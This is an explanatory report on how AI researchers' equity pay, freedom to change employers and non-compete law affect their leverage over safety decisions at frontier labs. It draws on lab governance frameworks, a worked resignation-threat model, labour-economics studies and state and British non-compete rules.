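# Researcher mobility, equity pay and safety governance at AI labs

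## How AI researchers are paid and who decides on safety at a lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Meta's AI research arm. They compete for a small number of researchers, who can change employers easily and who take much of their pay in equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows the share price. Both the freedom to leave and the equity might affect how carefully a lab behaves. Managers may hold back from something dangerous for fear that researchers they badly need will leave. But researchers whose savings grow with the company's valuation also have a reason to want the next model released soon. Hardly anyone has measured either effect inside an AI lab, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other industries.

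### Which decisions raise safety questions

Training a new model takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Starting a training run is already a safety decision, because nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, and because someone could steal it. The lab's own engineers then usually use the model for code and experiments before the lab releases it to the public, and an unreliable model with access to the company's systems can do harm at that stage too. The lab also decides how much of its budget for staff and computing power goes to testing and safeguards, and how much to making the next model stronger.

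Safety governance means the rules, bodies and people that can delay, change or stop a lab's decision to train, use or release a model on safety grounds. The labs have written part of it down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. It covers continued development, internal use and deployment, and commits the company to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The risks in question are severe, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

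*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy once implied a pause if Anthropic could not keep risks at an acceptable level, though with an escape clause. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's reason, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic (2026) later clarified in its public log of changes to the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which makes it more important who at the company makes that decision.

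Binding promises about spending are harder to find. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals but did not.

### Who has the last word

OpenAI says that a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, no longer sat on it. The advisory group's members are OpenAI staff, and the company did not name them when it published this framework in April 2025.

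Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the company's risk report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk (roughly, how little its model adds to the danger that exists anyway). Williams and Freund suggest a broader rule requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it has the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

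The trust also matters because it sits above the board. According to Fortune (2026), a body devoted to the mission controls a public benefit corporation at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI that body is a non-profit foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

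Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trust's four current members, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, stresses that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they elect. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside large listed companies that have no comparable body, and the executives and directors of Alphabet and Meta make the final decisions there.

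### What staff can do without a veto

Ordinary researchers have almost no formal role in these arrangements. Anthropic is a partial exception because it issues its employees a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That power is unusual for staff, but it does not give them a vote on whether a particular model is released. Staff at Anthropic can also report suspected breaches of the scaling policy through an anonymous channel. Anthropic records that in February 2026 it gave them a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, under a policy that also covers retaliation.

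Yet executives depend on staff for most of what they know about a model. Researchers design the tests, run them and argue over ambiguous results. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as partly a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, and staff supply that evidence and much of the judgement. A team that will not vouch for a model can make its release awkward, even if nobody is obliged to follow the team's advice.

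Researchers are also hard to replace. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, describes a few companies hiring repeatedly from the same small pool. Google had just lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Companies pay again and again to recruit or keep the same people. Research also depends on trust and on knowledge that a team builds up over years, so a departure can interrupt a project and unsettle the colleagues who stay. A manager who wants to avoid these losses has some reason to listen to a researcher's objections.

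Managers can also change who is heard on safety. In July 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and gave the work to senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a way to bring safety work closer to model development, CTech reported. The objection, in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI still showed restraint without the old team in August, when it slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold. But it did not disclose who made that decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers forced it, advised it or only carried it out.

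### From offer letter to cash

A researcher's pay includes a salary, often a cash bonus, and a part that depends on what the company is worth. That last part usually takes one of two forms. A share option is a right to buy a share later at a price that the company fixes on the day of the grant. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $250, the option is worth $150, but if the share falls to $80, the holder has no reason to use the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service. The holder pays nothing for the share, so the unit is still worth $80 if the share falls to that price. For years OpenAI used a third form, the profit participation unit, which gave the holder a claim on a portion of the company's future profits, up to a cap, instead of a share.

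OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

In a hypothetical example of equity pay, a researcher joins a private lab that promises her 4,800 restricted stock units in her offer letter, at a time when investors value a share at $100. The grant is worth $480,000 on paper, but she owns none of it on her first day.

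The units become hers gradually, on a schedule known as vesting. The usual schedule at American technology start-ups lasts four years and begins with a cliff, a first period in which nothing vests at all. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, gives the standard cliff as one year, after which the first quarter of the grant vests at once. If the researcher resigns in her eleventh month, she leaves with nothing from the grant. At twelve months she receives 1,200 units, and on a typical monthly schedule she then receives another 100 each month. (OpenAI has since dropped the cliff for new staff.)

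Suppose the share price has reached $250 after two years. If she leaves, she keeps her 2,400 vested shares, worth $600,000, but loses her 2,400 unvested units, also worth $600,000. The pay a person gives up by leaving, including any unpaid bonus, is called forfeited pay. Her unvested units were worth $240,000 when she signed the offer letter, so the company's success has more than doubled what she would lose by leaving, even though her contract hasn't changed.

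She still cannot easily sell her vested shares, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange and the company can often block a private sale. Some companies therefore organise a tender offer, in which investors buy vested shares from staff at a set price, usually up to a limit. If the limit is a quarter of her vested shares, she can sell 600 shares for $150,000 before tax. Walker observes that OpenAI's equity is far easier to turn into cash than equity at an ordinary start-up, which helps to explain why people accept so much of it.

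The other route to cash is an initial public offering (IPO), which lists the company's shares on a stock exchange where anyone can buy them. Existing holders normally still have to wait before they can sell. This waiting period, called the lock-up, is meant to stop insiders from selling a large number of shares right after the listing.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the complicated lock-up in Anthropic's November 2026 listing, which limits when holders can sell their shares. On the first day of trading, current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares in total. The lock-up releases further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares, from several kinds of holder, on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion can be sold shortly after the annual results, and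 the rest in stages over the next year. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November, and people whose shares were locked could not sell at the higher price.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can generally sell their shares once their stock units vest, because Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded. The value of those shares also depends on a whole advertising and technology business, so the release date of one model probably affects their wealth less than it affects the wealth of a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic.

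### Exit, voice and which way they push

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit is leaving, and voice is staying and trying to change things by complaint, protest or proposal. A researcher who thinks her lab is about to release a dangerous model can resign, or she can argue in meetings, file a report or sign a letter. Managers may listen to her more if she could easily move to a rival, but she then also has less need to stay and argue. Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is the attachment that keeps people in place long enough to try voice first.

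Researchers' freedom to leave does not necessarily favour caution. Top researchers told Axios that they also want plenty of computing power, a say in what the lab builds and room to follow the technical approach they believe in. A researcher frustrated by waiting for safety tests can threaten to resign as credibly as one alarmed that the lab skipped them, and a lab that wants to keep both may well side with whichever it finds harder to replace. If the researchers most worried about safety leave first, the lab also loses the staff most likely to object next time.

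Equity also gives researchers mixed incentives on safety. A faster release may bring in revenue and raise the share price, but a serious accident could lower it by causing lawsuits, regulation or a collapse in customers' trust. A researcher with most of her wealth in unvested units has a strong financial reason to keep quiet and stay at the lab. Once she has sold enough vested shares to live on, though, she can afford to resign on principle, which few employees in other industries can.

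Shares also affect who applies for the job. In the months before Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. An unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable, because people who joined mainly for the shares may be less inclined to risk them over a safety dispute than people who joined for the mission.

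## When a threat to resign can change a lab's decision

Managers at an AI lab have reason to listen to researchers they cannot easily replace, but cancelling a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars is a much bigger concession than listening. Whether a threat to resign changes the decision depends on how many people would actually leave and how much the lab would lose with each departure. A two-step model with invented numbers illustrates this. It is not a published result, and nobody has estimated its terms at a real lab.

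### The arithmetic of a threat

The first step concerns a single researcher whose lab has decided to do something she considers unsafe. The personal cost of staying, d, is the sum that would just compensate her for working at the lab after that decision. The gain from the best outside job, g, is how much better off she would be there than in her present job, before she counts the pay she forfeits. Her forfeited pay is U. She leaves if

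d + g > U

If a rival's offer is worth $350,000 more than her current job to the researcher who would forfeit $600,000 in unvested units, before counting that loss, she resigns only if she would give up more than $250,000 to avoid the guilt, reputational harm or worry of staying. If the offer is worth over $600,000 more, she will leave whatever the lab decides, and her manager gains nothing by giving way. Only people who would stay after a safe decision and leave after an unsafe one put pressure on the lab. Generous outside offers therefore don't always increase the staff's bargaining power, because some people who might have objected take the offer instead.

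The second step concerns the lab. Let n be the number of people whom managers expect to lose because of the decision. L is the loss from each departure, including delayed projects and knowledge that goes to a competitor, and G is what the lab gains by going ahead instead of taking the safer course. The lab backs down if

n × L > G

Suppose an early release is worth G = $500 million to a lab and each departure costs it L = $10 million. The break-even point is then 50 departures. If 40 researchers credibly threaten to resign, the lab stands to lose $400 million and goes ahead with the release, but if 60 do, it stands to lose $600 million and backs down.

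Managers can also pay objectors to stay. If a bonus of $3 million would keep each of the 60, the lab spends $180 million, releases the model and is still $320 million ahead. Other researchers may threaten to leave if the release is delayed. If 15 equally valuable people would resign over a delay, going ahead saves the lab another $150 million. G is then in effect $650 million, and 60 objectors are no longer enough to change the decision. However, L probably rises as more people leave, because a team of 80 can cover for two absent colleagues but not for 40.

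### Knowing, agreeing and being believed

Staff cannot object to a decision they have not heard about. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google developed in secret until the news broke in August 2018. Two anonymous employees wrote at the time that staff campaigns against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". An AI lab can hardly hide a public release from its own researchers, but test results showing that the release is dangerous may reach only a few of them.

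Those who do know must also agree that the decision is unsafe, and test results are often ambiguous enough for competent people to disagree. For a researcher who thinks the release is fine, d is zero. If 50 of 150 hard-to-replace researchers think the release is unsafe, the lab would break even only if all 50 were ready to leave.

Managers also have to believe that the people threatening to resign will do it. Suppose 100 people sign a letter threatening to resign, and managers would back down if they expected 60 departures but not if they expected 40. Whether the letter works then depends on their guess about how many signers are sincere. Signing a letter is easy, and people often agree with a critic who resigns without resigning themselves. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still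 working there, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

Still, some people in AI leave over such matters. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. An unnamed OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This is one person's view, but it suggests that at least some of the people who fund the labs take the threat seriously.

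### Leaving one at a time or together

Suppose one of the 60 objectors resigns alone. She gives up $600,000, and the lab loses $10 million, a fiftieth of what it stands to gain from the release. Her colleagues see the release go ahead, which gives them little reason to follow her. If a few do follow each month, the lab can hire replacements or reassign work between departures, so it never faces the $600 million loss at once. Each time, managers compare G, the gain from the release, with the loss from the next resignation. Resignations after the release cannot undo it.

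A researcher who wants the release stopped is also tempted to let 60 colleagues threaten to resign while she keeps her shares. If everyone reasons this way, nobody threatens to resign, even in a lab where most people object to the release.

A conditional pledge would address both problems. Each person promises to resign if the lab goes ahead with the release and at least 59 others have made the same promise. A trusted outsider, such as a lawyer, keeps the names and shows them to management only when the count reaches 60. Below that number, nobody resigns, nobody loses unvested shares, and managers never learn who signed. At 60, managers face the whole loss at once, while they can still change course. Some crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

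The signatories need not all set the same condition. For example, 5 researchers might be willing to leave regardless, 20 if at least 5 others did, and 35 if at least 25 others did. If they act in sequence, the 20 wait for the first 5, and the 35 wait for both groups, so if one of the first 5 hesitates, only 4 people leave. With a register of everyone's conditions, the other 59 could still leave together, because their joint departure would meet each person's condition.

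The closest case to a resignation threat in Belfield's history is a boycott by outsiders. In April 2018, 50 signatories pledged to end all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not do such work. The threat was collective and came with a clear demand, which probably helped. But the signatories were giving up collaborations rather than their jobs, and KAIST may have sacrificed very little by making the promise.

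Researchers at a lab would find a pledge to resign harder to sustain. No court is likely to make anyone resign, so the pledge depends on signatories keeping their word. The lab can also pay some of them to stay once it sees the names. If exactly 60 people sign and the pledge lapses below 60, the lab can end it by persuading one person to stay with a $3 million bonus. With 90 signatories and the same threshold, it has to win back 31. Organisers therefore need to recruit well beyond the minimum, but approaching more colleagues raises the risk that somebody tells management early.

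Persuading colleagues to join a threat to resign may require evidence that the company considers secret. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took the dismissals as a signal of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate. Whatever those three did, an organiser who shares test results with colleagues could give the company grounds to fire them.

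### How much pay people give up for their values

A resignation threat is credible only if people will accept a real loss for their values. The best measurements of this willingness come from outside AI labs.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the multiple job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received. Comparing jobs across different people would have been misleading, because the strongest scientists tend to get offers that are both better paid and more scientifically attractive. Offers with more room for science, such as the freedom to publish, paid less, and this held among non-academic jobs alone. However, publishing also helps a scientist's career. The result shows that researchers will trade pay for the kind of work they want, but it doesn't show that they would do so to prevent harm.

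*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) comes closer to the question. It compares how immoral people in Switzerland rated various industries with wages from the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. Among industries the researchers chose themselves, including tobacco, weapons and gambling, hourly wages were 14.8% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality. To guard against having picked industries that suited their theory, they had research assistants who did not know the research question choose a second set. The premium there was 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative sample. These estimates control for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, among other things, but unmeasured differences between industries could still explain part of the gap.

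For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, premiums of 7.4% to 14.8% come to $74,000 to $148,000 annually. Over two years, even the higher figure adds up to only about half of the $600,000 that the researcher in the example would forfeit. This estimate is crude because it applies premiums from Swiss industries to American AI labs. The premiums are also what employers pay people who take the job, and those who refuse it presumably need more.

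An experiment by Schneider and colleagues gives some idea of how much more people want to be paid for dishonest work. They put 240 participants into small labour markets, where workers named the wage they wanted over 15 rounds. In some markets the job was to give a client harmless advice, while in others it was to dishonestly recommend an option that lost the client money and cut a donation for children's malaria treatment. The wage for honest work settled near 2.90 Swiss francs. Dishonest work paid about 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap did not shrink as workers watched others earn the higher wage.

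Before the market opened, a game tested whether participants would lie for money at others' expense. Those who had not lied for gain applied for the dishonest job 61.6% of the time, compared with 90.6% for those who had. When they didn't apply, they gave up a wage of as much as 50 francs, and about a fifth of them never applied in any round. A lab could not keep people like that with a bonus. But the market filled many of the dishonest jobs. Participants who had lied for gain worked in them in about 76% of rounds, and those who had not did so in about half. A lab that can find enough willing people therefore has less reason to worry about resignations.

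A second experiment fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing one no longer prevented any harm, and let workers reduce the harm at a small cost to themselves. Someone who cared only about results should have taken the job, but morally motivated participants still tended to refuse it. If AI researchers feel the same, some will resign because they do not want to take part, even when they could do more good by staying. This makes their threats to resign easier to believe, but the lab may lose them even when their departure changes nothing.

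Evidence from AI labs is mostly anecdotal. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a sign that a company's safety record was starting to matter in recruitment. Leike had led safety research at OpenAI and publicly criticized its priorities when he resigned. His new job sounded almost identical to the old one, so he could act on his objection without giving up the work. A competitor with a reputation for caution raises g for the people whose d is high.

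### Why AI researchers had bargaining power before 2020

The belief that AI researchers can restrain their employers is older than today's labs. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to vote with their feet, because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield opens with that remark and asks why activism in the field from 2013 to 2019 achieved as much as it did. For instance, staff protests helped end Google's Project Maven contract with the Pentagon.

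Belfield, following labour economics, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side by refusing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own costs. These two abilities are roughly L and U in the two-step model. Skilled replacements were hard to find, and a lab could not carry on with a skeleton crew. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, a sign that demand exceeded supply. Technology products also needed constant maintenance, so a company could not rely on what its staff had already built. Companies that sold to the public had to worry about their reputation, which made Google easier to pressure than a contractor like Palantir.

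Poor organisation weakened the workers' position. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say publicly, even after leaving. Belfield thought the field's shared culture partly made up for this, since researchers attended the same conferences and had similar views about responsible work, but he doubted whether that culture would survive rapid growth.

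This explanation of some successes is plausible, but Belfield did not test it by comparing a large set of successful and failed campaigns. He acknowledges that protests over contracts with American immigration agencies had no such clear result. He also could not say how scarce researchers were, because estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000.

He expected the supply of researchers to grow, which would weaken their bargaining position unless demand kept pace. He was thinking of people trained in doctoral programmes, online courses and coding boot camps. By 2026 the labs also had AI systems as a source of research labour.

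### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In an October securities filing, the company put the share above 90% for September. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, covers a broader estimate of Claude's role in research and development, which Anthropic based on ratings by its own models. The same estimate for February was under 1%.

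If an agent can take over a departing engineer's tasks the next morning, L falls. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of software error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. In a safety research project, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and Claude agents later closed 97% of the same gap. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

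The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, that a resignation could now stop more work. Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust, and that each researcher now directs far more work than before. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce around four times as much with Claude as without any AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, infers from the growth in code that coding agents alone more than doubled output per researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old. If it is right, a resignation could stop about twice as much work as before, unless a colleague can take over directing it.

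Whether resignations outweigh the lab's gain depends on how much of a researcher's work the agents can do without her. Suppose again that a departure initially costs $10 million. If agents can take over 26% of her work, and the rest has doubled in value because she directs more of it, L rises to $14.8 million and 34 resignations are enough to outweigh the $500 million gain. If agents can take over 80% and the rest has doubled in value, L falls to $4 million and the lab can ignore up to 125 resignations. These cases are illustrations rather than estimates, because Anthropic's 26% describes the company's work as a whole, not any one person's.

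It is also unclear how much progress depends on researchers rather than computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that productivity rose fourfold and disputes Anthropic's view of what such a gain would achieve. Anthropic's estimate implies that researchers would have to work roughly 40 times faster to double the pace of progress, whereas Redwood's guess is about five times. If every doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same proportion, losing a fifth of that labour would slow a lab by about 4% on Anthropic's estimate and 9% on Redwood's. Anthropic's estimate therefore implies that a threat to resign is much weaker, at least if the people who leave are of average ability.

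A lab may also lose more by delaying when research is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. At double the pace, a month's pause gives up twice as much progress, so G rises, in addition to any change in L. The central estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

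Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant acceleration in its progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This suggests its engineers had lost little of their leverage. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

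For the most sought-after people, L does not seem to have fallen yet. Pay packages for the most elite researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, as Curi notes, and the labs were still poaching senior scientists from one another in the summer of 2026. Companies would be unlikely to do this if agents could replace those scientists. Engineers who mostly carry out other people's plans are in a weaker position, and leverage may be shifting to a smaller group. Six researchers who would each cost the lab $100 million have as much leverage as 60 at $10 million. The six could more easily agree on a joint threat, but the lab would also have only six people to win over, and they may not be the ones who worry about safety.

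Automation could make organising harder for everyone else. One Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, which created "a little mutual awareness", but now ask Claude instead. Another said that on some days everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are only two anonymous remarks, but they matter because staff need to understand the work before they can object to it, and to know and trust one another before they will risk their jobs together.

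## Non-compete law and what it does to researchers' freedom to leave

A researcher's threat to resign carries more weight if a rival lab could hire her right away, and in some places her contract can prevent that. A non-compete agreement bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. She normally signs it with the rest of her contract, long before any quarrel with the company. If she later resigns to join a rival, her old employer can ask a court for an injunction forbidding her to start the new job. Where the law allows these clauses, judges usually enforce one only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential plans, and is reasonable in length and scope. Few disputes reach a judge, because the new employer may withdraw the offer after receiving a letter from the old employer's lawyer.

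Non-compete clauses are normal in the contracts of American chief executives. *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants* (2015) covered 874 contracts that listed companies gave their chief executives between 1996 and 2010. Four in five contained a non-compete, commonly for one to two years.

In the resignation model, a non-compete weakens the threat to resign because it makes leaving more expensive for the researcher and less damaging to the lab. The researcher in the earlier example would leave for a rival only if she would give up more than $250,000 to avoid staying. If a non-compete delays her new job by a year and the wait costs her $400,000 in pay, that threshold rises to $650,000, or to $350,000 if her old employer pays her $300,000 during the wait. Suppose also that $4 million of the $10 million the lab loses with each departure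 comes from knowledge reaching a competitor, and that a year's delay makes that knowledge worthless. The lab then loses $6 million per departure, so it takes about 83 resignations instead of 50 to match a $500 million gain from an early release.

The clause covers only competitors, however, so a researcher who leaves on principle can usually still join a university, a charity or a government testing institute, though probably for much less money.

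### California's ban

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California, where non-competes for employees have been void since 1872 under what is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, in a case about an accountant whose contract barred him from serving certain clients after he left. Since January 2024 the statute itself has required courts to follow that reading. The text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* voids any non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless one of the code's exceptions applies.

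Two other changes took effect at the same time. Section 16600.1, which the guide Vaquill (2026) quotes from the official text as it stood in October, makes it unlawful even to put a non-compete in an employment contract. Employers also had to tell affected current and former staff in writing by 14 February 2024 that their old clauses were void. Section 16600.5, reproduced in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*, extends the ban to non-competes signed anywhere and at any time, and forbids employers to try to enforce them even if the person worked outside California.

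The ban has limits that matter in AI. A founder who sells her start-up can agree not to compete with the buyer, so a researcher who arrives through an acquisition may have less freedom than a colleague who applied for a job. Since January 2026, California's section 16608 has also restricted "stay-or-pay" terms, which require employees to repay money if they leave early, but a company can still reclaim part of a discretionary signing bonus if it meets several conditions, including a two-year limit.

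Moving to California does not always free someone from a non-compete signed elsewhere. Michael Hermalyn left the betting company DraftKings, based in Massachusetts, for a rival's office in Los Angeles. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law anyway and upheld an order that stopped him from competing in the United States for a year. A researcher who leaves a lab's office in another state for California runs a similar risk if her old employer sues first in a court willing to enforce the contract.

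### The abandoned federal rule and the split between states

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, adopted a rule that would have extended something close to California's ban to the whole country. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have invalidated 30 million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. He had voted against it as a commissioner, arguing that the FTC had no power to make it. A federal judge in Texas agreed and set the rule aside in August 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect.

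The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop its appeals. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects the agency to challenge particular companies' non-competes case by case instead. The rule would have changed little for researchers in California. Elsewhere, researchers' freedom to leave still depends on the state they work in, and state laws have diverged further since the rule failed.

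Washington State, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, has moved closest to California's approach. It currently allows non-competes for workers who earn above a threshold, and few AI researchers would earn less than that. A law that the governor signed in March 2026 removes the threshold. According to Akin's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements* (2026), nearly every non-compete in the state, past or future, becomes void on 30 June 2027. Until then, a highly paid researcher in Seattle may still have to comply with hers. Employers have until October 2027 to notify the people affected, and each violation carries a $5,000 penalty plus legal fees (Jones Day, 2026).

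The Washington law will also ban contract terms that let people join a competitor but cancel their benefits if they do, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Parsons Behle quotes the definition, which covers any agreement that makes a person "return, repay, or forfeit any right, benefit, or compensation" for taking other lawful work. The law would presumably stop a lab there from cancelling a researcher's vested shares because she joined a rival. Ordinary vesting should still be allowed, because a researcher who leaves loses her unvested shares whatever she does next.

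Faegre Drinker lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans, while Gordon Rees' *Breaking the Bind* adds Montana and Wyoming. The lists differ partly because some bans have large exceptions. Wyoming, for instance, still allows non-competes for executives and managers.

Florida's CHOICE Act, by contrast, strengthened non-competes when it took effect in July 2025. It doubled the maximum length of the agreements it covers from two years to four, according to A&O Shearman's *Florida Choice Act bolsters enforceability of noncompete and garden leave agreements*. The act applies to high earners at companies with their principal place of business in the state (Adams, 2025, *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida*). Greenberg Traurig reports that the employer must advise the worker in writing that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least seven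 days to review the agreement. The act also covers people who work for a Florida company from another state. None of the four labs has its headquarters in Florida, but four years is longer than the period between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, so a researcher who served out such a clause would return to a field that had changed greatly.

### Britain and the reported restrictions at Google DeepMind

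Google DeepMind is the only one of the four labs with its headquarters outside California, and its London staff work under English law. English courts presume that a restraint of trade is void, but they enforce a non-compete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months, according to Boys & Maughan's *Government Seeks Views on Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*.

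Fortune (2025) relayed a report that DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to twelve months against some AI researchers, who stayed on the payroll during that time. Around the same time, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that every week a DeepMind employee asked him in despair how to escape a notice period or non-compete. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had his own reasons to complain. But the reported length matters because a lab can release more than one new model in a year.

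These clauses have evidently not stopped people from leaving DeepMind for competitors. The data company Zeki estimates that, of those who left in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), so at least three in five joined a direct competitor. The figures combine London with other offices and do not show how long anyone waited before starting a new job, so non-competes may still delay many researchers without keeping them from competitors permanently.

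British ministers proposed a three-month limit on non-competes in 2023 but never enacted it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade issued a working paper with four options, according to Mondaq: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below the threshold combined with a three-month limit above it.

The choice between a complete ban, a pay threshold and the combined option matters a great deal to AI researchers. One suggestion would set the threshold at £125,140 a year (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). A researcher earning £200,000 with a twelve-month clause could move immediately under a complete ban, after three months under the combined option, and only after the full year under the threshold alone. Australia is taking the threshold approach. In September, its assistant minister for competition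 presented draft laws that would scrap non-competes only for workers earning below A$190,100 (Leigh, 2026).

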